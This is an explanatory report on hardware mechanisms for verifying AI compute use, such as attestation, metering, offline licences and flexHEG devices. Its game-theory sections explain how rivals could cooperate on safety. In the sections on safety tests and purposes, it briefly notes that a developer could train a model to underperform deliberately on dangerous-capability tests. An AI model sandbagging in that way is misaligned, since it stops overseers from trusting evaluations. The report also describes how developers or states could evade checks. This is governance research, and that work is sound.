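# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for verifying AI development and their effect on competition between developers

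## What are hardware-enabled mechanisms, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of AI chips, or of equipment attached to them, that report, prove or restrict how the owner uses the chips. AI governance researchers have been designing them since about 2023. Their main purpose is to let rival AI developers, or rival governments, check that the other side is following agreed safety rules. A regulator could also use them to check domestic companies.

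The problem can arise between just two developers. Suppose each is about to release a powerful AI model and could first spend three months testing it for dangerous abilities. Each would accept the delay if it were sure the other had too. But neither can see inside the other's data centres, and a developer that waits alone may lose its market to the other. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described rivals who would all prefer to do more testing but cannot verify that their competitors are matching their caution. This can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the mere suspicion that competitors are breaking the rules can lead everyone to race ahead.

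Governments are in the same position. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing work on the most advanced AI if its risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, cite his answer as an example of the "assurance dilemma". Inspectors are the traditional remedy, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm a safety claim may also see enough to copy the technology. A neutral party who reported only whether each side had complied would avoid this problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust, and propose using a device on the chip instead.

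### Why attention falls on chips

Developing an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, which is the number of operations used to train or run the model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these inputs and judged compute the easiest to govern. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Very few firms make these chips, sellers can withhold them from buyers, and inspectors can count them and look up their speed. By contrast, data, algorithms and a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that make up the finished product, are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Shavit adds that once someone has trained a model in breach of a rule, its weights can spread undetected and run on consumer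 hardware, which is a reason to check for breaches during training.

A few companies dominate the production and ownership of advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Rules for these chips would leave almost all other computers unaffected, since O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

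Newer methods weaken the argument from size because they let a developer spread one training run over many small sites on ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer that keeps every site at or below the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the strictest registration threshold in the literature. Hardware for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers, would cost about $31 million, which many firms could afford. At 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion and the developer would have to run 4,706 sites, which would be hard to keep secret.

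Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are a response to the difficulty of verifying how AI chips have been used. Advocates of compute governance often compare chips with uranium, which international inspectors already track. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe. Training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and Shavit notes that the two differ at most in code and data. Counting a developer's chips therefore shows only what it could have done with them, and establishing what it did requires a record made while the chips are in use.

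### What the mechanisms do

O'Gara and colleagues define hardware-enabled mechanisms broadly, as functions performed by the hardware used to develop or run AI systems, including network cards and switches as well as AI chips. Some mechanisms would need only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, rather than a new chip design.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring reveals what a chip is doing without interfering with it. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone determined to cheat could defeat them.

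Verification lets a chip's owner prove a claim to someone who has reason to doubt it. IFP, a US think tank, compares this to a used car's odometer, which lets an honest seller prove how far the car has gone to a buyer who would otherwise have to guess. A chip can provide similar proof through remote attestation, a signed message that shows a distant party what software and settings the device is running.

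Enforcement mechanisms stop a forbidden use. iPhones contain a security subsystem, the Secure Enclave, that helps to keep unauthorised or corrupted apps from running. The equivalent for AI is the offline licence, a cryptographic key that a regulator issues for a fixed amount of computation. When the licence runs out, the chip slows drastically or stops. This is politically much harder to accept than a meter. A government might well let a rival read its meters but refuse to let that rival shut off its chips, and Ansari expects many states to find remote disablement unacceptable for this reason.

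Some of the claims that a HEM might support are much harder to verify than others, and location is among the easier ones. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A meter could support claims about the amount of compute used, and Petrie and colleagues envisage a device that certifies that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations without disclosing the exact number. Claims about cluster size, meaning how many chips exchange data at high speed, matter because a developer could otherwise report only half of the chips in a training run.

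The most ambitious claim to verify is that a developer ran an agreed safety test on a particular model and obtained a particular result, without revealing the model's weights. The chip would certify that the test ran, but this would provide little assurance if the test were easy to fool. A developer could train a model to underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem.

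Specialists disagree about whether AI verification can work between hostile states. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, records estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### When assurance helps

Even a perfect device would change behaviour only under certain conditions, and game theory offers a compact way to state them. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that express how much each player values each outcome. Here the players are developers A and B. A developer cooperates if it keeps to the agreed safety measures and defects if it breaks them for an advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) stresses that companies that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. An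 equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In the tables, A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are illustrative.

**Table 1. A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and so does B, because the game is symmetrical. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which gives each of them 2, although both would get 4 by cooperating. Suppose a HEM makes A certain that B is cooperating. A will still defect, because it now knows that it can safely get 5 instead of 4.

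**Table 2. A stag hunt**

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The second table is a stag hunt, named for two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It differs from the first only in that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because skipping the tests risks an accident that would outweigh the benefit of being ahead. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium because neither player gains by defecting alone, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

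A's choice depends on the probability *x* it assigns to B cooperating. A's expected payoff is 4*x* if it cooperates and 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or *x* + 2, if it defects. Cooperating is better when 4*x* exceeds *x* + 2, which happens when *x* is above two thirds. If A thinks B is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects, even though mutual cooperation is the outcome it likes best. If a HEM raises *x* to 0.9, the expected payoffs become 3.6 and 2.9, and A cooperates.

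In Table 1, the same rise to 0.9 gives A an expected payoff of 3.6 from cooperating and 4.7 from defecting. Something else has to lower A's payoff from defecting while B cooperates from 5 to below 4. A penalty might do this, as might the prospect that B will notice the breach and drop its own safety measures before A has gained much.

Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a quantity in these tables. Trust is *x*, the shared gain from cooperation is the 4, the exposure of a developer that cooperates alone is the 0, the advantage of one that defects alone is the 5 or the 3, and the shared harm from mutual defection is reflected in the 2. A device that only reports acts directly on trust, and its effect on the other four factors depends on what the parties do with the report. Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem also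 covers both games. It requires only that each party thinks defection is in its interest given what it expects the others to do, while the stricter textbook definition requires that defection be in its interest whatever they do. Much of the optimism about HEMs depends on that difference, because hardware can change expectations far more easily than it can change the value of winning.

### Who the players are

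A and B may be companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing capacity used by five leading developers in December 2025. They range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's Superintelligence Labs in between. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The firm that would have to install a HEM is therefore often a cloud company, not the developer whose conduct is in question.

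A and B may also be states, especially the United States and China, which act largely through such companies. A government cannot keep a promise about training runs unless the firms on its territory comply. Shavit distinguishes domestic oversight, in which a regulator can fine or prosecute a company it catches, from international oversight, in which other governments or an international body do the checking. In both settings, Shavit calls the party that must show compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, and assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is reasonable for a company that fears regulators, but less so for a state willing to leave an agreement openly.

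### From compute governance to draft treaties

Early work developed alongside US export controls. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in 2023 Shavit suggested that verified agreement on permitted uses might make it possible to avoid or reverse such restrictions. Under Shavit's proposal, firmware would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, inspectors would compare these with the developer's training records, and chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues set out the general case for governing compute, and two US research organisations, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security, published reports on governance features for chips. RAND's covered offline licensing and the "fixed set", a limit on how many chips can connect at high speed.

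In 2025 the proposals became more ambitious. Petrie and colleagues introduced the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, whose rules authorised parties could update after the chip was sold. Part III of the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguished verification-based agreements from ruleset-based ones, in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveyed the options on the premise that some parties will see a benefit in cheating and that goodwill will not be enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) favoured purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. By November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) had proposed a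 full treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use.

Work from 2026 has been more sceptical. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, still required basic development. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors and only four for on-chip verification, and overall the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. Researchers have since begun to work on that gap. In November, Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even a 16-chip site draws roughly 20 times the power of a typical household, too much to go unnoticed on a residential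 meter.

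## How can a chip prove what it has been used for?

Most proposals for proving what a chip has done rely on a chain of evidence that starts with a secret number inside each chip and ends with a signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Each link depends on the ones before it, so breaking any one of them is enough to cheat.

### From a secret key to a checked rule

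The chain starts with two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. O'Gara and colleagues propose that the chip generate the pair itself, because a factory that made the keys elsewhere and copied them in might keep a copy. Engineers call the component that holds the private key the root of trust, because every later step in the chain depends on it. A valid signature shows which device a message came from, but not whether the message is true, because a signing module that receives a false meter reading will still sign it. An attacker who extracts the private key can make any computer impersonate the chip.

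The next step is a measured start-up, in which the device computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that matches it. Many devices add Secure Boot, which blocks any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and rollback protection, which blocks older versions that might lack the required logging. Attackers have beaten Secure Boot by disturbing the voltage at the moment of the signature check, so that a bad signature passes. Even when the start-up works as intended, a hash only identifies the firmware, so someone still has to read the code to know whether it contains a back door. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could collude with a developer to sign firmware with a hidden way of turning the logs off.

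The device then signs its measurements and sends them to the verifier, who compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. This process, called remote attestation, usually depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that protects a program and its data even if someone has compromised the operating system. Phones already use TEEs to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

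Attestation can show that an approved program ran, but not that it was the only one. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a developer can still run other software, with no checks built in, on the same machine. Scale is also a problem, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips.

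To close the first gap, the chip needs a log that covers all of its activity. Users can reset the performance counters on today's chips, so O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that users cannot reset, together with monotonic counters, which can only go up and which keep their value when the power is off. Storage that survives a power cut is slow and wears out, so a chip cannot save a new total after every operation. It could save one every hour, and a capacitor could hold enough charge to save the latest total if the power fails. For rare events, such as the activation of a licence, the chip could permanently burn one tiny fuse each time. Such a log would record how much work the chip did, but not what the work was for or which other chips took part.

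The last step is to check the log against the agreed rule. A human auditor could do this, but would see a good deal of the developer's confidential work. The device could instead run the check itself and reveal only whether the rule was met. Petrie and colleagues describe a system of signed "receipts" for this. If three chips report that they contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, the devices can add up the receipts and issue a new one stating only that the total was below the limit. This works for any rule that a programmer can state exactly, such as a limit on operations, but not for a requirement that the model be "safe".

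### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would combine all these steps in one device. Its guarantee processor would be a small general-purpose computer that measures the AI chip's activity, checks it against the rules and signs the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 identical computing blocks on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can detect when a chip misreports its own calculations.

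They also want the design to be open source. A government will not put a rival's device in its data centres if the device might allow spying or sabotage. A guarantee processor is simple enough that its makers could publish everything about it without revealing the design of the AI chip beside it. Inspectors could then pick finished devices at random, scan them and compare them with the published plans. Another safeguard is to install three processors from different manufacturers, have each run the same instructions, and accept the majority result when they disagree.

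The reliability of the processor's information depends on where it comes from. The processor could measure the chip's power use from outside or read its memory through a spare socket, but an attacker could tamper with that side connection and supply false readings. Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. The processor can then monitor the chip without needing to know its internal workings. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, which lets the processor identify exactly which chips are working together.

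Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. The figure is 11% for all traffic to and from its memory, and 0.5% for the slower connection to the rest of the data centre. The lower overhead is one reason they favour building the interlock into the network card, which handles that slower traffic and which data-centre operators can already swap for another maker's. However, the large cloud companies have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

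A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor. Under a verification-based agreement, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, because inspectors will visit and a state that wants to appear compliant will not risk being caught. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the enclosure must disable the chip before an intruder can disconnect the guarantee processor, because a state that has decided to break the agreement openly does not care what inspectors find. A conductive mesh in the walls could detect a breach, because cutting it changes its electrical properties. The enclosure might then wipe the keys, send a destructive voltage through the chip or ignite a thin layer of reactive metal on the chip's surface.

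AI chips are hard to seal in an enclosure. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving room for a probe. The chips also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to faulty hardware. If nobody may open the enclosure for repairs, operators will have to install spare chips inside it and accept some waste.

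As of April 2025, only four devices on sale held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably break into even the best enclosures available. Their case for flexHEGs therefore depends on thousands of enclosures being much harder to break into than one. A training run needs thousands of chips, and a state would have to open their enclosures without leaving a trace while inspectors sample them and intelligence agencies look for signs of the effort.

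The guarantee processor would accept an update to its rules only if it carried valid signatures from a set number of parties, say five out of seven. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones, and an update could change the signing rules for later updates. A later section discusses the political question of who should hold the signing keys. If the device only reports, updates can be voluntary, because each report includes the version of the rules it refers to. If the device enforces the rules, the system needs some way to compel updates, because an owner who dislikes a new version could otherwise choose not to install it.

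### Offline licensing

The usual answer is the offline licence, which lets a chip do only a fixed amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this requires a meter to track the chip's use and a throttle to enforce the limit. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data transfers or energy. James Petrie's 2024 design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and hard to falsify.

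Three features protect the licence from abuse. The issuer signs it, so the owner cannot forge one. It names a particular chip, so the owner cannot use it on another. It carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. These protections fail if the owner can tamper with the meter or bypass the throttle. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of processors they already own.

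An expiring licence is a more reliable way to switch off a chip than an order to stop, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the order, but could not prevent the licence from running out. The licence can arrive on a memory stick, so the method also works in data centres with no internet connection. An issuer could require proof of compliance before each renewal and set a minimum version of the rules in each new licence. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months, but much shorter licences would burden every operator and make any delay by the issuer expensive.

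### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare software, firmware, hardware added to existing machines and hardware built into new chips. The options that would take longest generally offer the best security.

**Table 3. Options for adding guarantees to AI chips**

| Option | Security | What it requires | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software running in existing TEEs | Weak against skilled attackers who have the machine in their hands; can verify use but not block it | Processors already on sale, and at first auditors to read the logs | Near term |
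| New firmware | Harder to replace than software, but open to attacks on Secure Boot | Help from the component's maker, who must sign the code | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted hardware | Better, though easier to detach than built-in hardware | An outside research effort of $10 million to $100 million | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Hardware built into new chips | Best | A redesign by each chip company | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |

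The last figure adds the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for chip companies to build the hardware into their designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years they then allow for the new generation to make older chips useless for frontier work. It is counted from when the manufacturers begin. The research budget covers a tamper-evident enclosure, a network-card interlock and software for automatic checks. Their estimates for the separate projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, which would cost little compared with a single large data centre. They would accept a 1–2% increase in the cost of a data centre in normal circumstances, and up to 20% if political leaders were committed to the idea.

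They aimed to have flexHEGs ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. That was optimistic by their own estimates. Work that started when the report came out in April 2025 would have produced a retrofit between 2027 and 2029, and built-in hardware would not have displaced older chips until the end of 2028 at the earliest. Only software could plausibly have met the date with time to spare. Petrie and Aarne think it may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a serious attack on the system. They see it as a stopgap for verification between states, to be backed up by seals, extra sensors and intelligence work. Other researchers would avoid trusting the chip at all by putting the measuring equipment on the network cables, an approach discussed in the next section.

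### Counting operations

Metering each chip produces thousands of separate totals, which are hard to combine into one figure for a model without counting some operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

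Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate entry for every contributing chip. The list is sent with the data. When a chip receives a list, it keeps the higher of the received figure and its own for each contributor. In the example, A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and the sum is correct. The list is small enough to be practical, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

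A developer could still try to hide operations by doing part of the work elsewhere and bringing in the result disguised as training data. One defence is to log a hash of everything that enters the cluster and have an auditor confirm that the files with those hashes are what the developer says they are. Another is to delay the use of any unexplained data. If the delay is three months and no run may exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer trying to reach 10<sup>27</sup> in stages would need about two and a half years.

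The count also has to cover chips that the company says it used for something else. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that reports using 80% of a data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, when it is actually using the whole data centre to train one model. To rule this out, the company has to produce receipts for all of its declared chips and show that they add up to the site's full capacity, including idle time. This check doesn't cover chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

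### Telling training from other work

Some rules apply only to training, so enforcing them requires distinguishing training from other uses of AI chips, such as running climate models and answering users' questions. Large training runs are recognisable because many chips work at a steady, near-maximum rate and exchange data in regular bursts. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that software could learn to classify workloads from such signs. A developer could respond by adding pointless calculations to disguise the pattern, or by dividing the job among several cloud companies.

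A classifier will also make mistakes. If it flags innocent work, the developer may have to reveal that work to show that it was allowed. Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder to fool, but a state could probably steal it, and an agreement between rivals may require that everyone can inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the old logs and running each improved classifier over them, so that a developer who escapes notice today could still be caught in five years. This would deter only companies or states that want to look compliant.

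Petrie and Aarne have more confidence in a method that relies on declarations. The developer's software would declare each step as the AI chip performs it, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a block to another chip. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. This would produce a verified map of the whole computation, which a program could use to work out whether training took place. Each chip would generate perhaps only 10 kilobytes of description a second, but a cluster of 100,000 would generate a gigabyte a second, so the devices would have to summarise the map as they worked. They regard this as the most valuable advance that a research programme could make, but think it needs a lot of research before anyone can use it.

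### Snapshots and recomputation

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's 2023 proposal. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and store a hash of the copy where the owner could not alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that led to exactly those weights. There are so many possible sets of weights that a false transcript is very unlikely to lead to the right one. The inspector could test the transcript by repeating parts of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run,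 and the results would probably still not match perfectly.

Shavit proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering and read the hashes directly, rather than rely on chips to report their own hashes, since an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the security features. The sample size needed depends on *u*, the share of the developer's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and *k*, the average number of snapshots that a chip saves between inspections. A chip picked at random holds incriminating evidence with probability *r* = *u*(1 − e<sup>−*k*</sup>), and the probability that none of *n* inspected chips holds such evidence is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

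A developer with 100,000 H100s would need 3.8% of them to complete a forbidden run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days. With one snapshot every ten days, *k* is 3 and *r* is 3.6%, so inspectors need to check 63 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit's figure for the year is 771 chips. It falls to 60 for a run roughly ten times larger and rises to 24,300 for one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The method is therefore practical only for the largest runs. It also guarantees detection only of runs at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't show a violation.

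The number of inspections needed is proportional to the number of chips. A developer with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, would face about 13,000 inspections a year to detect a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is manageable, since Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

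A harder problem was that Shavit had no reliable way to tell which chips were training models and should be saving snapshots. Until someone found a way, owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

Two recent methods still rely on recomputation but do not need security features on the AI chip itself, which matters because many chips already in use lack them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a company that adapts a model for a client divides the job into blocks and commits to a hash of the model's state at each boundary. The client can later choose some of the blocks and have a TEE on an ordinary processor recompute them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a similar way to verify training on older hardware, in which a fast but untrusted AI chip does the heavy calculation and a trusted processor rechecks random parts of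 it.

### Proving that a model passed a test

Hashes can also tie a test result to a model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system for a model owner and an auditor who do not trust each other. It keeps the model's weights secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the owner. A TEE starts up and attests to its own software, then receives the encrypted model from the owner and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It then releases a single score, along with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test program and the test questions.

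Schnabl and colleagues tested their system with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect a version running on AI chips with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. That would still be much cheaper than zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical way of proving a result without revealing the inputs, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes as prohibitive.

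Two details of the experiment matter for any treaty. First, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the available memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The certificate was accurate, but only for the compressed model. Their solution is to have the TEE also certify which original the compressed version came from, but the verifier must still judge whether the two are close enough. Second, everyone involved had to trust Amazon, which made the TEE. Repeating the test on several companies' hardware would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the model.

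A certificate about a tested model is also of limited use if the developer then offers the public a different one. A TEE can attest that a particular answer came from a particular model, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that customers could not get this attestation from Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock, two of the main services businesses use to access AI models.

### An example from start to finish

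Suppose two rivals agree to train no model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and to release none that scores above 20% on a test of cyberattack ability. One owns 80,000 chips of roughly H100 speed, all with flexHEGs. It trains a new model on 50,000 of them for 40 days at 40% of their maximum rate, which comes to about 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It wants to prove, without showing anyone its data or weights, that it has kept the agreement.

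Before the run, both sides approve the firmware and the test, and each keeps the hashes. The verifier already has the public keys of all 80,000 chips. The developer switches the chips off and on again to clear their memory, and each guarantee processor sends a signed report of the firmware it has loaded. The verifier checks the reports against the hash of the approved firmware.

During the run, the interlocks record hashes of the training data as it comes in, and a supervised auditor at the developer's site confirms the source of a sample. Every exchange between chips includes the list of operations. The guarantee processors recheck randomly chosen calculations to make sure the reported work is the work being done.

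At the end, the devices add up the entries and compare the total with the limit. They sign a certificate stating that the weights with a certain hash took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to produce. The exact total stays private, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash.

Next, the developer loads the finished model into a protected environment, and the other side loads the encrypted test. The device computes the model's hash, runs the test and signs a second certificate, which states that the model with hash W scored below 20% on the test with the approved hash. Because W appears on both certificates, the verifier knows they refer to the same model. If the developer trains the model further, the hash changes and the second certificate no longer applies.

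The developer says the other 30,000 chips were serving customers. At full speed, they could have performed 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 40 days, enough to break the limit on their own, so the developer must supply receipts showing that none of their work went into a forbidden run. The verifier has good reason to believe the claim, at least for the chips on its list, only after inspectors visit and examine a random sample of the enclosures.

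Nobody has yet run this procedure on a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues have shown that the test certificate works on a small scale. The method for counting operations across a cluster still exists only as a design.

### Purposes and tests

A treaty might require some information that can't be determined from a chip's calculations. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The calculations are the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A guarantee processor can enforce a distinction between good and bad uses only if they differ technically.

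It also cannot track results once they leave the protected hardware. A developer could train several models, each under the limit, and combine them into a larger system that sends each question to whichever model handles it best. The guarantee processors would treat these as separate projects. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model trained with the same resources, and would set the limits lower to allow for it. They would also have developers tell a regulator what each model is for, so that the regulator could notice a series of suspiciously similar runs.

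A test certificate also covers only the prompts used in the test. In one of Schnabl and colleagues' trials, the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of 500 prompts. The signature makes that figure hard to dispute, but it does not certify how the model answers other prompts. Hiding the questions from the developer makes it harder to train a model to do well on them. Even if the questions are hidden, a developer could still train a model to underperform on tests in general. The training record might reveal this, but Petrie and colleagues say that detecting it without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult.

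## How can use be checked without trusting the chip, and how would hidden chips be found?

A signed report from a chip is only as trustworthy as the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. If a Chinese developer uses American chips, Beijing has to consider whether the chips contain a hidden way to spy on the work or shut it down. Washington has to consider whether Chinese chips will sign any report their owner wants, if the developer uses those instead.

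Similar suspicions have arisen before. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Chips also have accidental flaws. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the technologies that it and AMD use for confidential computing and roots of trust. Nobody can repair a flaw in the circuitry after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. There is also no reliable way to inspect a finished chip for sabotage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś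 and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that none of the methods for checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient by itself against a highly capable adversary.

One response, suggested by Aarne and Petrie, is for two rival blocs each to make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and for the device to lock itself if the two processors ever give different outputs. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other. The part that compares the outputs still needs an enclosure that everyone trusts, which might mean one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs make each other's guarantee processors,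 because a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

The other response is to leave the AI chip alone and measure what it does from outside. This could also work for the millions of chips that companies have already installed.

### Watching declared chips from outside

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden chips. An agreement is roughly as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a developer that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely.

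For declared chips, Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of external device. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier compares it with what the declared job should have produced. Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power use and temperature. If a data centre is also doing secret work, its declared jobs will seem too slow for the hardware, or the chips will use more power than those jobs require. Even a single meter for the whole building can provide useful information. Parshall cites 2026 work in which Kimpson, Baker and Graham distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) by how a facility's power use varied over time. However, sensors have a margin of error, so a small violation could go undetected.

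A rival could also sabotage these devices, but they are much simpler than an AI chip, so the two sides could vet them the same way as a guarantee processor. The two sides could also physically limit how much data each device can send.

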